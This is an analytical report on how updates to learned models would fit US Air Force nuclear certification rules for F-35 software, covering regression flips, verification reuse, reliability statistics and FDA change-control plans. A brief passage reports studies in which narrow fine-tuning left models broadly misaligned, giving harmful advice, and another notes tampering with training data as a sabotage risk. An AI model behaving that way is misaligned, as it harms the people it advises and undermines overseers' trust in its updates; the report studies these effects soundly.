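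### The cost of holding back and of moving forward

If the nuclear squadrons stay on an old version, they wait longer for security fixes and new functions. By Masiello's count, a jet that received neither the 2025 upgrade nor the one due in summer 2026 could be missing thirteen Block 4 capabilities. But a squadron that stays on an older release also avoids the faults in 30R08, which testers found had broken functions that worked before.

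A split fleet also means that pilots who move between squadrons have to learn both versions, and maintainers have to keep track of which jet has which. The older version becomes harder to support over time. DOT&E reports that most of the programme's developmental test aircraft already have TR-3, which leaves fewer jets for testing a fix to TR-2 software.

Updating the nuclear squadrons' software requires verification, and the capacity to do it is probably limited, although nobody has published the number of qualified verifiers or the hours that a release requires. Verifiers and developers have to take turns in any laboratory they share, so nuclear verification may delay conventional software. A release for both TR-2 and TR-3 could require two sets of checks. Other aircraft also need the Safety Center's attention. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Tabor and Bailey (2026)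 listed continued nuclear certification of the new B-21 bomber among the work in the fiscal 2027 budget.

The Air Force could reduce the work by certifying only some releases. Suppose the fleet gets one release a year and nuclear certification of each takes another six and a half months. That is about half the time between the F-35A's verification report and its safety letter.

| Policy | Certifications in six years | Longest extra wait for a fix |
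|---|---|---|
| Certify every release | 6 | 6.5 months |
| Certify every second release | 3 | 18.5 months |
| Certify every third release | 2 | 30.5 months |

The "extra wait" is how much later the nuclear squadrons receive the fix than the rest of the fleet. Skipping releases saves less work than the middle column suggests, because the verifiers still have to consider every change since the last certified version. The waits would be shorter for releases that need only regression testing.

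A squadron might instead fly the newest software on conventional missions and reload the certified version before nuclear duty. This would require fewer certifications, but reloading and checking the jets would take time, which is scarce in a crisis. Pilots would also have to switch to a version they had not flown recently.

Lockheed Martin could add an urgent fix to the certified version and leave out the rest of the new release. The verifiers would then have far fewer changes to examine. But the company would have to maintain two versions of the software, and someone would still have to show that the fix had not disturbed the nuclear functions.

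## Where could a learned model sit, and what would updating it trigger?

Engineers can retrain a machine-learning model in minutes, but more than a year passed between the verification report and the safety letter for the F-35A's nuclear software. Lockheed Martin has flown a learned model on the F-35 to help the pilot identify radars, but public accounts of that test don't mention a nuclear role for the model. If the Air Force wanted to use a model closer to the nuclear mission, the checks after each update would depend on which software contained it. Retraining a model inside nuclear critical software would require new independent verification, if the Air Force could certify such a model at all. Retraining one inside mission planning software on the ground would require no nuclear safety design certification, even though the update could change what people decide.

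### What has flown on the F-35

The F-35 can fail to identify a radar that transmits in a way not covered by the jet's library of known signals. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a case from patrols near Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. Intelligence reports placed a Russian SA-20 air defence system in the area, but the jet did not identify it as one. Colonel Craig Andrle, who then led an F-35 wing, thought the Russians might have been using a mode they had reserved for war.

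Project Overwatch is Lockheed Martin's attempt to deal with such signals faster. During a flight from Nellis Air Force Base, a model running on the jet's computers resolved ambiguous signals and put its own identification on the pilot's display. Lockheed Martin (2026) called this the first time a "tactical AI model" had done so in flight. Engineers then labelled new emitters (sources of radio signals, such as radars) with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and reloaded it for the next flight.

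Those minutes cover only part of the work, and as Trevithick points out, nobody has published the total time needed to get the data to the engineers and the updated model back to the jet. The existing method can also be fast. *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Air Force wing responsible for mission data can update a growing number of systems in hours, although older aircraft may wait months.

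Lockheed Martin paid for Overwatch without an Air Force contract and described integrating it into the F-35 only as a possibility. Overwatch has been tested but not fielded. Learned models in the other positions considered here are hypothetical.

### New parameters are new software

A learned model consists of parameters, often millions of numbers, and a program that uses them in a fixed series of calculations. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Retraining usually replaces the parameters and leaves the program unchanged.

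The Department of the Air Force counts both data files and "external parameters" as software, though a developer might argue that updating a model changes only data. Its software manual never mentions machine learning, and whoever wrote the phrase probably meant ordinary settings, but it fits a model's parameters well. A retrained model in a nuclear function would be a new configuration, which the Air Force could not put into operational use until it was certified.

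The rules pose a severe problem for a model that learns in flight. The manual forbids software to modify its own instructions or those of any other application. Taken literally, that rule might allow in-flight learning, because only the model's parameters would change. The certification rule is harder to avoid, because the software on the jet has to be identical to the certified configuration, and the first thing the model learned would make it different. Verifiers also could not have tested parameters that the model learned after they finished their work.

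Overwatch avoids this problem because its engineers retrained it on the ground. Trevithick calls a system that updates itself mid-mission a "holy grail" of electronic warfare, so it is still a goal. If engineers retrain a model on the ground and freeze it before flight, the likely results are as follows.

| Position | Example | Likely check after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inside nuclear critical software | A fault detector that can make the bomb safe | Cross-check analysis by independent verifiers |
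| Supplying navigation or targeting data | Position fixes from radar images | Technical evaluation by independent verifiers, or the developer's regression testing if an exemption applies |
| Helping the pilot identify threats | Project Overwatch | Automated regression testing if the model is isolated; otherwise the Safety Center decides |
| Mission planning on the ground | Ranking routes to a target | No nuclear safety design certification |

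### Inside nuclear critical software

Every signal that readies the bomb must start with an action by an authorised person, so a model could not give consent to prearm. But the Department of the Air Force treats human intent as implicit in the command that makes the bomb safe, and lets an automated system send that command after detecting a failure. The most plausible role for a learned model is therefore a fault detector that could only make the bomb safe. It would still be nuclear critical, because it would initiate a critical signal, and a missed fault could leave a prearmed bomb ready when it should be safe.

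The verifiers would first have to read the model. All source code should be "intelligible and easily audited", including automatically generated code. A small model's program might be a few hundred lines long and easy to follow, but its parameters are much harder to audit. They are just numbers, like the entries in an ordinary table of constants. However, a reviewer can check each entry in a table of radar frequencies against a specification, while a single parameter usually has no meaning by itself.

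For the same reason, the developer would struggle to trace each safety requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. A neural network may have no such part. Source code "should" be intelligible, so the Safety Center may have some room to accept other evidence, but safety requirements "shall" be traced, and a programme that could not trace them would need a formal deviation.

Some standard tests would also reveal less about a learned model. The manual recommends finding unused code by checking that the tests have executed every statement in the program. A neural network runs nearly all its statements for any input, so a single test could execute almost all of them and reveal very little about the model's behaviour. The verifiers must also show that the system performs only authorised functions, "and nothing else". They can argue this from the logic of ordinary code, but they would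 have to rely much more on trials for a learned model. It takes about three million trials without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below one in a million.

The rules on reproducible software are easier to meet, at least in part. Software must behave reproducibly both when developers compile it and when it runs. This rules out just-in-time compilation, which produces machine instructions while the program is running, because the result can vary between runs. New software should be in Ada, C or C++. Machine-learning engineers often work in Python with just-in-time compilers, but they can convert a finished model into plain C with fixed parameters. Software responsible for the make-safe command also may not use random execution or allocate new memory as it runs. A simple frozen fault detector can obey both rules.

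It is less clear whether training counts as part of the build. If it does, the verifiers should be able to repeat the training from the same data and get exactly the same parameters. With ordinary training they often can't, because it starts from random values and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Engineers can control both, but this usually makes training somewhat slower.

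If training does not count, the verifiers can compile the parameters they receive and compare the result with the developer's program bit for bit, but the two would match even if somebody had tampered with the training data. The stricter reading, which counts training, better suits cross-check analysis because the analysis has to include a search for sabotage, but the manual does not specify which reading applies.

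The manual doesn't ban learned models by name, and a frozen one could probably satisfy the rules on self-modification and programming languages. The rules on readable source code and traceable requirements are much bigger obstacles. Even if the Safety Center accepted a model once, verifying it again after each retraining would take a lot of work. Retraining may slightly alter every parameter, so verifiers couldn't concentrate on a few changed lines as they can after a programmer fixes a bug.

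### Supplying navigation or targeting data

A model might instead work out the jet's position by comparing radar images with a stored map. Such a model, or one that passed on targeting data, would normally need a technical evaluation. The Department of the Air Force applies the same rules on readable source code, self-modification and reproducible builds to both grades of independent verification. Moving the model one step away from the critical signals would therefore avoid few of the difficulties.

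Navigation software has two exemptions. The first covers information that can only block a critical signal, such as a warning that stops a release when the jet's position looks wrong, as long as the aircraft does not also use that information to validate the target's location. The second covers independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena. If the aircraft combined the radar model's positions with those of an inertial system, the model might not need independent verification at all. The programme office would only have to document its reasoning.

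The exemption for independent sources is riskier with a learned model. If engineers train the radar model on recorded flights and use the inertial system's positions as the correct answers, the model could learn the inertial system's systematic errors. The two sources would then tend to be wrong together, so they would no longer be independent, even though they rely on different physics. Retraining could create this dependence without any change to the code or wiring. To catch the problem, a programme office would have to ask where the training labels came from.

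A model's mistakes also differ from the damaged memory, crashed programs and malformed messages that the manual's safeguards are mainly designed to detect. If a model mistook one stretch of coast for another and reported a plausible position, checks for those faults would not detect the error.

If an exempt model sends its output to software that can affect critical signals, the Safety Center would probably require regression testing after each retraining, which the developer would do itself. Independent verifiers keep their tests secret, and that would be especially useful here because a developer who knows the test cases can train the model on them. A good score would then be little evidence of how the model handles other cases.

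### Helping the pilot identify threats

A threat identification model like Overwatch could be much easier to update if it met the strict isolation conditions for continuous delivery, because a retrained version could then enter service after automated regression tests. But Lockheed Martin built Overwatch into the F-35's sensor fusion, and sensor fusion is the main reason to doubt that the aircraft meets those conditions.

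Without approved isolation, the programme office would have to consider whether each retraining could affect the nuclear certification. It could hardly do that between flights, so nuclear-tasked jets might have to keep a frozen model while conventional squadrons updated theirs daily.

The Air Force could deliver new parameters in the same way as mission data, but treating them as mission data would not remove the need to show that the nuclear functions are unaffected. Retraining a model to recognise one new radar may also change how it identifies others, whereas adding a radar to the mission data library leaves the existing entries unchanged.

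Even a perfectly isolated model could influence a nuclear mission through the pilot. A false warning of an air defence system might lead the pilot to turn back, or to take a longer route and run short of fuel, even though no critical signal had changed. A company spokesperson told Trevithick that during the Overwatch test the pilot received information from both the old identification system and the new one. A pilot can then notice when the two disagree. But this helps only if the pilot has time to compare them, and Lockheed Martin promotes the model partly by saying that operators "don't have time to synthesize data in combat".

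### In mission planning on the ground

The hardest case is mission planning software, which does not run on the aircraft. Planners use it before a flight to prepare the route, timing and targeting data. The Department of the Air Force exempts this software from nuclear safety design certification because the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data into the nuclear weapon system". Once the data is in the aircraft, it has to be protected as a critical signal. The exemption does not depend on how the planning software works, so it would cover a learned model as well as a simple calculator.

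In one hypothetical case, a model ranks routes to an assigned target by the danger from air defences and has always put the northern route first. After engineers retrain it on new intelligence, it puts the southern one first, and the planners accept the recommendation and enter the matching data. The certified software in the jet is bit-for-bit identical and functions exactly as before, but the aircraft now carries a nuclear bomb over different towns and approaches the target from another direction. The nuclear safety rules did not require anyone to review the update that caused this change. The new route may well be better, but the planners' only evidence for that is the model's ranking.

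There is a good defence of the exemption. Planning software cannot prearm or release a bomb. Whatever it recommends, a person has to enter the data, and the crew still needs a proper order and has to operate the controls. Certification also needs a limit, because planners rely on maps, weather forecasts and intelligence reports, any of which could mislead them, and the Safety Center could not certify them all. People on the ground usually have more time than a pilot to question a result or ask a colleague to check it.

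The objection is that entering data shows only that a person meant to enter it, not that they checked it or understood its source. People tend to stop checking a tool after seeing it give the right answer hundreds of times, a habit known as automation bias. If operators load a file from the planning software instead of typing in coordinates, they may never look at the individual values. A model can also influence a decision by leaving something out, because planners can reject a listed route but may not think of one the model ranked too low to display. In a crisis, planners could have as little time as the pilots for whom Lockheed Martin designed Overwatch.

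Both arguments are sound, but they concern different dangers. The surety standards are mainly meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and relying on a human action after planning makes sense for that purpose. The same action protects much less against a properly authorised mission that follows bad advice. This weakness matters more with learned models because their advice can change with each retraining, often for reasons that planners cannot inspect.

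### Does US policy on human control close the gap?

Congress declared in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, lists three ways this could happen: through the functionality of weapon systems, through the validation of messages from commanders, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use.

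Section 1638 has limited legal force. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the section's title calls it a "Sense of Congress", a form that normally expresses a position without creating enforceable duties. The section also allows AI to inform decisions. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves final authorisation to people.

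Congress has been considering stricter rules. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. It would also require rules on testing, verification and human oversight before the Pentagon fielded AI in weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval in July. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text.

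A route-planning model could comply with both the existing policy and the proposed ban, because it would not decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and a person would still take every action needed to use one. The proposed testing rules might cover it, but only if the Pentagon treated planning software on the ground as part of a weapon. Section 1638 applies more naturally to a model inside the aircraft, where an error could affect how the weapon system functions.

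A modest precaution would be to run the old and new versions of a planning model on the same problems for a while and show planners both results, much as the Overwatch pilot saw two identifications. If the versions disagreed when given the same intelligence, planners would know that the update had changed the advice and could look into why before entering any data. This would cost far less than certification, but the exemption leaves the decision to whoever runs the planning software.

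## How much does retraining change, and how much old test evidence survives?

A retrained model can be more accurate than the old one and still fail on thousands of cases that the old one got right. Tests that the old model passed are therefore weak evidence of how the new one would handle the same cases. Evidence about the average failure rate survives better, but an assessor can reuse it only with good reason to believe that the new model is no worse.

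### Why engineers cannot trace the change

When ordinary software changes, engineers identify the changed code and whatever connects to it, and retest only those parts. Nuclear safety regression testing relies on the same shortcut, which works because most of the program is unchanged and each section has a known function. A neural network has no such sections, because each answer depends on a large share of the parameters and each parameter contributes to many answers.

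Retraining also spreads its changes widely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) examined reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. In one model, 72 percent of the parameters never changed, 8 percent received adjustments that cancelled out, and 20 percent changed consistently. The changed parameters were scattered across nearly all of the model's matrices (tables of numbers), so engineers could not test them separately from the rest of the model.

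The count also depends on how far a parameter has to move before it counts as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) set the threshold at 1 percent of the standard deviation of the original values in the same matrix, and found that reinforcement learning had changed essentially no individual parameter. Many tiny changes can still add up to a different answer, so engineers can't work out which answers to recheck from the number of changed parameters or the size of the changes.

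### Counting what an update breaks

Engineers can instead compare the two models' answers. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way. Some later researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives a higher figure, especially when the old model was weak.

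Suppose that engineers run both versions of a model on the same 100,000 cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 93,000 | 2,000 | 95,000 |
| Old model wrong | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The update raised accuracy from 95 to 96 percent, but the new model gets 2,000 cases wrong that the old model got right. The negative flip rate is therefore 2 percent of all cases, or 2.1 percent of those the old model got right.

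A small regression test could easily miss this. If the developer retests 50 randomly chosen cases that used to pass, the chance that all of them pass again is (1 − 2,000/95,000)⁵⁰, or about 34.5 percent. The developer would need 141 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding even one negative flip, and finding one would reveal little about the other 1,999. These figures hold only if the test cases are a random sample. If most of the flips involved one rare radar mode that the tests left out, a much larger test could miss them too.

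The two accuracy figures alone would not reveal the problem either. They are compatible with anywhere from zero to 4,000 negative flips, since all of the new model's errors could be on cases the old one got right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) explains that newly correct answers offset lost ones in the average. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two hypothetical updates with the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

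It matters which cases flip between right and wrong, because they are not interchangeable. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. Similarly, a threat identification model that learned to recognise three minor radars and stopped recognising one dangerous missile system would score higher but might be worse for the pilot.

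### How many cases do real updates break?

The best recent figures come from language models, because several companies have released successive versions that anyone can download and compare. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested five updates within model families on six benchmarks. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation in the wording could not cause a flip. The table shows some of their results.

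| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Of these, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs (MBPP) | +2.2 | 257 | 26 (10.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
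| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +35.6 | 657 | 32 (4.9%) |

Every update in the table raised accuracy but also caused failures on some cases the model had previously got right. The size of the improvement is a poor guide to how many such failures occur. Gemma's score rose by 35.6 points, and it failed 4.9 percent of the cases it had previously got right. Mistral's score rose by 1.8 points, and it failed more than half of them.

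The highest rates probably overstate the danger for a model that is already accurate. The old Mistral model had solved only about a tenth of the problems, and some of its successes may have been fragile. Guessing also produces negative flips on multiple-choice tests. Two models that guess independently at yes-or-no questions will produce them on 25 percent of the questions. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the flips that guessing would produce. Their method would remove roughly 110 of the 365 flips in the Qwen result on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Qwen's school mathematics result is a better comparison for a certified model, because the old version was already about 90 percent accurate. The loss there was 2.6 percent, close to the rate in the worked example.

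These updates were also whole new versions, some of them a generation apart. Adding a few new radars to an existing model would be a much smaller change. Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. They found little forgetting when developers used a small set of worked reasoning examples to train a model that could already follow instructions. Most larger rounds of training caused low to moderate forgetting, and bigger models usually forgot less. This is good evidence against the older belief that further training tends to wipe out what a model knew. But some models trained on a narrow range of material, such as computer code, lost much more. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. One group of models, asked to choose a lettered option, answered with a number instead, which a person might understand but software expecting a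 letter could not process.

If engineers could predict which cases would flip, they could retest only those. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence worked fairly well on MMLU-Pro when the researchers already knew which cases the old model had got right. It ranked a flipped case as riskier than an unflipped one 82 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure fell to about 60 percent without that knowledge, which nobody has in live use.

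Sending the riskiest tenth of the questions back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three reported cases, by 1.8 points. The benefit was limited because the old model got some of those questions wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly.

### Side effects outside the target

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, can change behaviour unrelated to that task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that after a narrow fine-tune, 27.7 percent of 2,100 outputs were broadly misaligned, meaning that the model behaved badly well outside the subject of its training. The figure combines three training runs.

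*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation for a similar case, in which models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice. Safe behaviour on different subjects may depend on the same internal directions (patterns of activity in the network), so training that weakens a direction for one subject would weaken it for the others. The 2026 experiment supports this kind of explanation. When the researchers blocked one small set of directions throughout the fine-tune, misaligned outputs fell to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left them at 27.5 percent. Engineers can use this remedy only if they know which side effect to look for.

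In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B both became riskier on average in many categories, but safer on copyright, after fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model. In the legal-domain tests reported in *CapTrack* (2026), instruction fine-tuning reduced response coverage, roughly how fully a model answers, by 0.9 percent in Qwen models, 14.1 percent in Llama models and 18.5 percent in Gemma models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a training recipe that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

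The same mechanism applies to a radar classifier, because its answers about different radars also share parameters. These particular failures do not, because a classifier doesn't give advice or converse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes how adding a new category to a classifier moves the existing categories closer together inside the model. A slight shift in the boundary between two of them can then flip even an answer that the old model gave confidently. Teaching a radar classifier a new emitter adds a category in this way.

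### Training the new model to agree with the old one

During training, developers can reduce negative flips by teaching the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, setting a limit on the negative flip rate, or combining several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also describes keeping the old model running and choosing between the two models' answers case by case.

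Developers can also protect the cases that matter most. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, updated a Fujitsu model that classified images of cars for security uses. They suppressed regressions in one chosen class by changing what the training rewarded. A developer of a threat identification model might protect the most dangerous missile systems in the same way, and accept more flips among civilian radars.

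A model trained to agree with its predecessor also tends to repeat the predecessor's mistakes. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) tested this on a hospital model that ranked patients' visits and raised alerts for those at the top. The update gave the model laboratory results for some patients. Penalizing the new model during training for disagreeing with the old one reduced flips among patients without laboratory results in all three experiments, but the new model also corrected fewer of the old one's errors.

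A more basic limit for certification is that developers can penalise and count flips only on cases they have and for which they know the right answer. A low negative flip rate on those cases is useful evidence, but it does not rule out negative flips on signals that nobody has recorded.

### Changing only a small added module

Another way to limit the change is to freeze the old parameters and train a small module alongside them. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the module's output to that of the frozen layers. *What Broke & Why* reports that training a whole model moved the parameters about seven times as far as LoRA did. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in size and numerical precision.

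The main advantage of a separate module is that engineers can remove it and get the old model back exactly, with all its test evidence. Its small size also makes it easier to store and send to an aircraft. But while the module is active, even a small one can affect any answer, including those the old model got right.

The hospital study shows that problems can remain even when the old model's scores do not change. The researchers froze the original model and added a term for laboratory results. Patients without results kept their scores and relative order, but patients with results moved past them. When the system issued alerts for the top 20 percent of visits, it caught only 7.3 percent of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results. The most effective fix changed how the hospital drew up the alert list, without changing the model. A route-planning model could have the same problem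 if an added module raised the southern route's score above that of a top-ranked northern route whose score had not changed.

### Reusing a mathematical proof

Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. The hypothetical fault detector that could make a bomb safe would be a good candidate because it could be small and its main requirement is easy to state. It must send the command whenever certain readings pass a limit.

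Retraining invalidates such a proof, but engineers can reuse some of the work. A verifier often splits a hard problem into many smaller cases, and a split that worked for the old network may also work for the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that reusing splits made verification 2.4 times faster on average than starting from scratch, and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The best case was 43 times faster. The verifier still has to complete a new proof for the retrained network.

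*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that can carry a proof about a network over to its retrained version. Engineers give each parameter a permitted interval and prove the property for every network whose parameters stay within those intervals. If retraining keeps them there, the old proof still holds. Choosing the intervals is difficult because wider ones leave more room for retraining but require the verifier to cover so many possible networks that the proof may fail.

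Reusing proofs can bring little benefit even when the network does not change. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a method that saves an intermediate result from one proof and applies it to later questions about the same network. The benefit varied widely, and the method sometimes slowed verification. Their improved version was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one. They studied the method's limits on networks with only seven layers of 200 neurons each. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which a verifier can safely reuse what it has learned, but again only for a fixed network.

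Defining the property to be proved is often a larger obstacle than the computing time. Das and colleagues tested local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. A perfectly robust network can still give wrong answers. To prove that a model identifies a missile system correctly, engineers would need a mathematical definition of every signal the system can produce, and with that definition they would have little need for a learned model.

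### How many new trials does each release need?

Where proof is impossible, the developer has to rely on trials. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough consecutive passes to bring this chance down to 5 percent, which takes about 3/p trials when p is small.

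To show that a model meets a failure limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the programme releases four retrained models a year and no test evidence carries over between them, it needs 120,000 trials a year. A single failure raises the requirement for that release to about 47,000 trials, even if the failure happened by chance. The Air Force's limit on accidental prearm commands is one in a million, and testing four releases to that level would take 12 million trials a year.

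Engineers can run trials without flying by replaying recorded signals to each new model, which costs little once they have the recordings. But the recordings have to represent the signals the aircraft will encounter, and thousands of pulses from one radar on one afternoon can't be counted as independent trials.

The programme may also be able to reuse the same 30,000 recordings for every release instead of collecting 120,000 new ones. This is safe only while the developer cannot train on the failed cases. Even if the recordings stay secret, repeated pass or fail results gradually reveal something about them, so the verifiers would have to replace them from time to time.

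### Can the old model's record count?

Safety standards discourage engineers from arguing that a new version needs less testing because it improves on one that worked well for years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, acknowledge the objection that this requirement is too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how relevant.

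*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to calculate how far evidence about an old system supports confidence in its replacement. The assessor states what the evidence supports about the old system and how confident they are that the new one is no worse. The calculation then uses the least favourable pattern of failure rates that fits those statements, to avoid adding optimism that the assessor hasn't justified.

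Without new tests, even a little doubt that the replacement is as reliable as the old system greatly raises its worst-case expected failure probability. Suppose that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the replacement is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability for the replacement is still about 10 percent, because if it is worse, it might fail every time.

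A modest amount of testing removes most of this pessimism. In a similar example, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse. Ten tests without a failure lower the worst-case expected failure probability from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent, and 1,000 lower it to just over 0.1 percent. The old evidence helps, but no number of further tests can bring the figure below 0.1 percent unless the assessor also has evidence that the old system failed much less often than that.

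Stronger claims therefore require much more confidence in the improvement. Littlewood and colleagues compared their method with the classical calculation, which leaves out the old system and requires about 4.6/p trials to support a failure probability of p at 99 percent confidence. An assessor who was 90 percent confident in the improvement needed 100,000 trials to support a failure probability of about 1 in 8,800, while the classical calculation required 40,394. An assessor who was certain of the improvement needed just over half the classical number for a stricter claim. The comparison is not exact, because their method gives a worst-case average and the classical calculation gives a confidence limit. Still, for demanding claims, being fairly sure that the new version is better may not reduce the testing needed.

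Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the starting estimate for the new one leads to too much optimism once test results arrive, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. If the old system had a high failure rate, tests would probably have exposed it quickly. The new system might be just enough better to pass the same tests and still fail too often, and the starting estimate doesn't account for this possibility.

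Salako and colleagues applied the approach to a claim that a system fails less than once in 100 million runs, with 95 percent confidence. The 3/p rule would require 300 million runs without a failure. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the design meets a goal 100 times stricter needs only 75.5 million, without using an older version's record. Adding a short record from the older version did not reduce that number, but a longer record did, in some cases to zero. The benefit depended on strong confidence in the improvement. Changes in that confidence made no difference while it was below the assessor's confidence in the design goal.

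### What would show that a retrained model is no worse?

For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor might cautiously put 50 percent confidence in the new version being no worse than the old, since programmers improve software more often than they damage it. They would allow much higher confidence if the new system were the old one with an extra safety check. Retraining has no similar structure to argue from, so most of the confidence has to come from comparing the old and new models on the same cases.

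In the worked example, that comparison is decisive. The update changed the result in 5,000 cases, of which 3,000 were corrections and 2,000 were negative flips. If the two models were equally good on average, a gap of 1,000 would be about 14 standard deviations from the expected gap of zero. The new model therefore fails less often on average, despite the negative flips.

The same method is much weaker when failures are rare. Suppose the old model failed on 10 of the 100,000 cases and the new one failed on 8 different ones. The new model may be better, but chance could easily explain the difference. It is therefore hardest to be confident of an improvement in very reliable models, whose old evidence would be most worth keeping.

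Average performance can also improve while dangerous failures become more common. If the new fault detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more real faults, it might make fewer errors in total and still leave the bomb less safe. The assessor would have to make a separate claim for each kind of failure that matters, with fewer cases to support each one.

The old record also has to be accurate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the conservative approach to records that leave some doubt about which kinds of failure occurred. The assessor then has to assume the least favourable history that fits the record, which lowers the confidence the record can support. This would be a problem for the F-35, whose official reliability figures miss many in-flight resets. Thousands of flying hours with few recorded failures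 would be much weaker evidence if nobody knew how many failures had gone unrecorded.

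## Can changes to a learned model be approved in advance?

US medical device regulators already approve some changes to learned models in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the retraining and the tests each new version must pass, and the regulator reviews this plan once. Each version still needs new test evidence, but not a new approval. A similar plan could suit a learned model that is isolated and plays no part in the F-35's nuclear functions. It would be a poor fit for nuclear-critical software, because the developer does most of the testing and good test scores do not rule out sabotage.

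### How the FDA approves future changes

The maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again.

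FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for a learned model have three parts. The agency's summary of the August 2025 reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three. The guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell and the FDA can have it seized.

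The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often it will happen and whether every device will receive it. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, the maker might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another brand of scanner, or adapt the model to a group of patients for whom it originally had too little data. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

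The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. It also has to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, so that small losses don't add up. For example, a monitor might detect 95 percent of emergencies, and each update might be allowed to lose up to one percentage point. If the maker compared each version only with the one before it, ten updates could lower the detection rate to 85 percent. Comparing each version with the original as well keeps the rate at 94 percent or higher.

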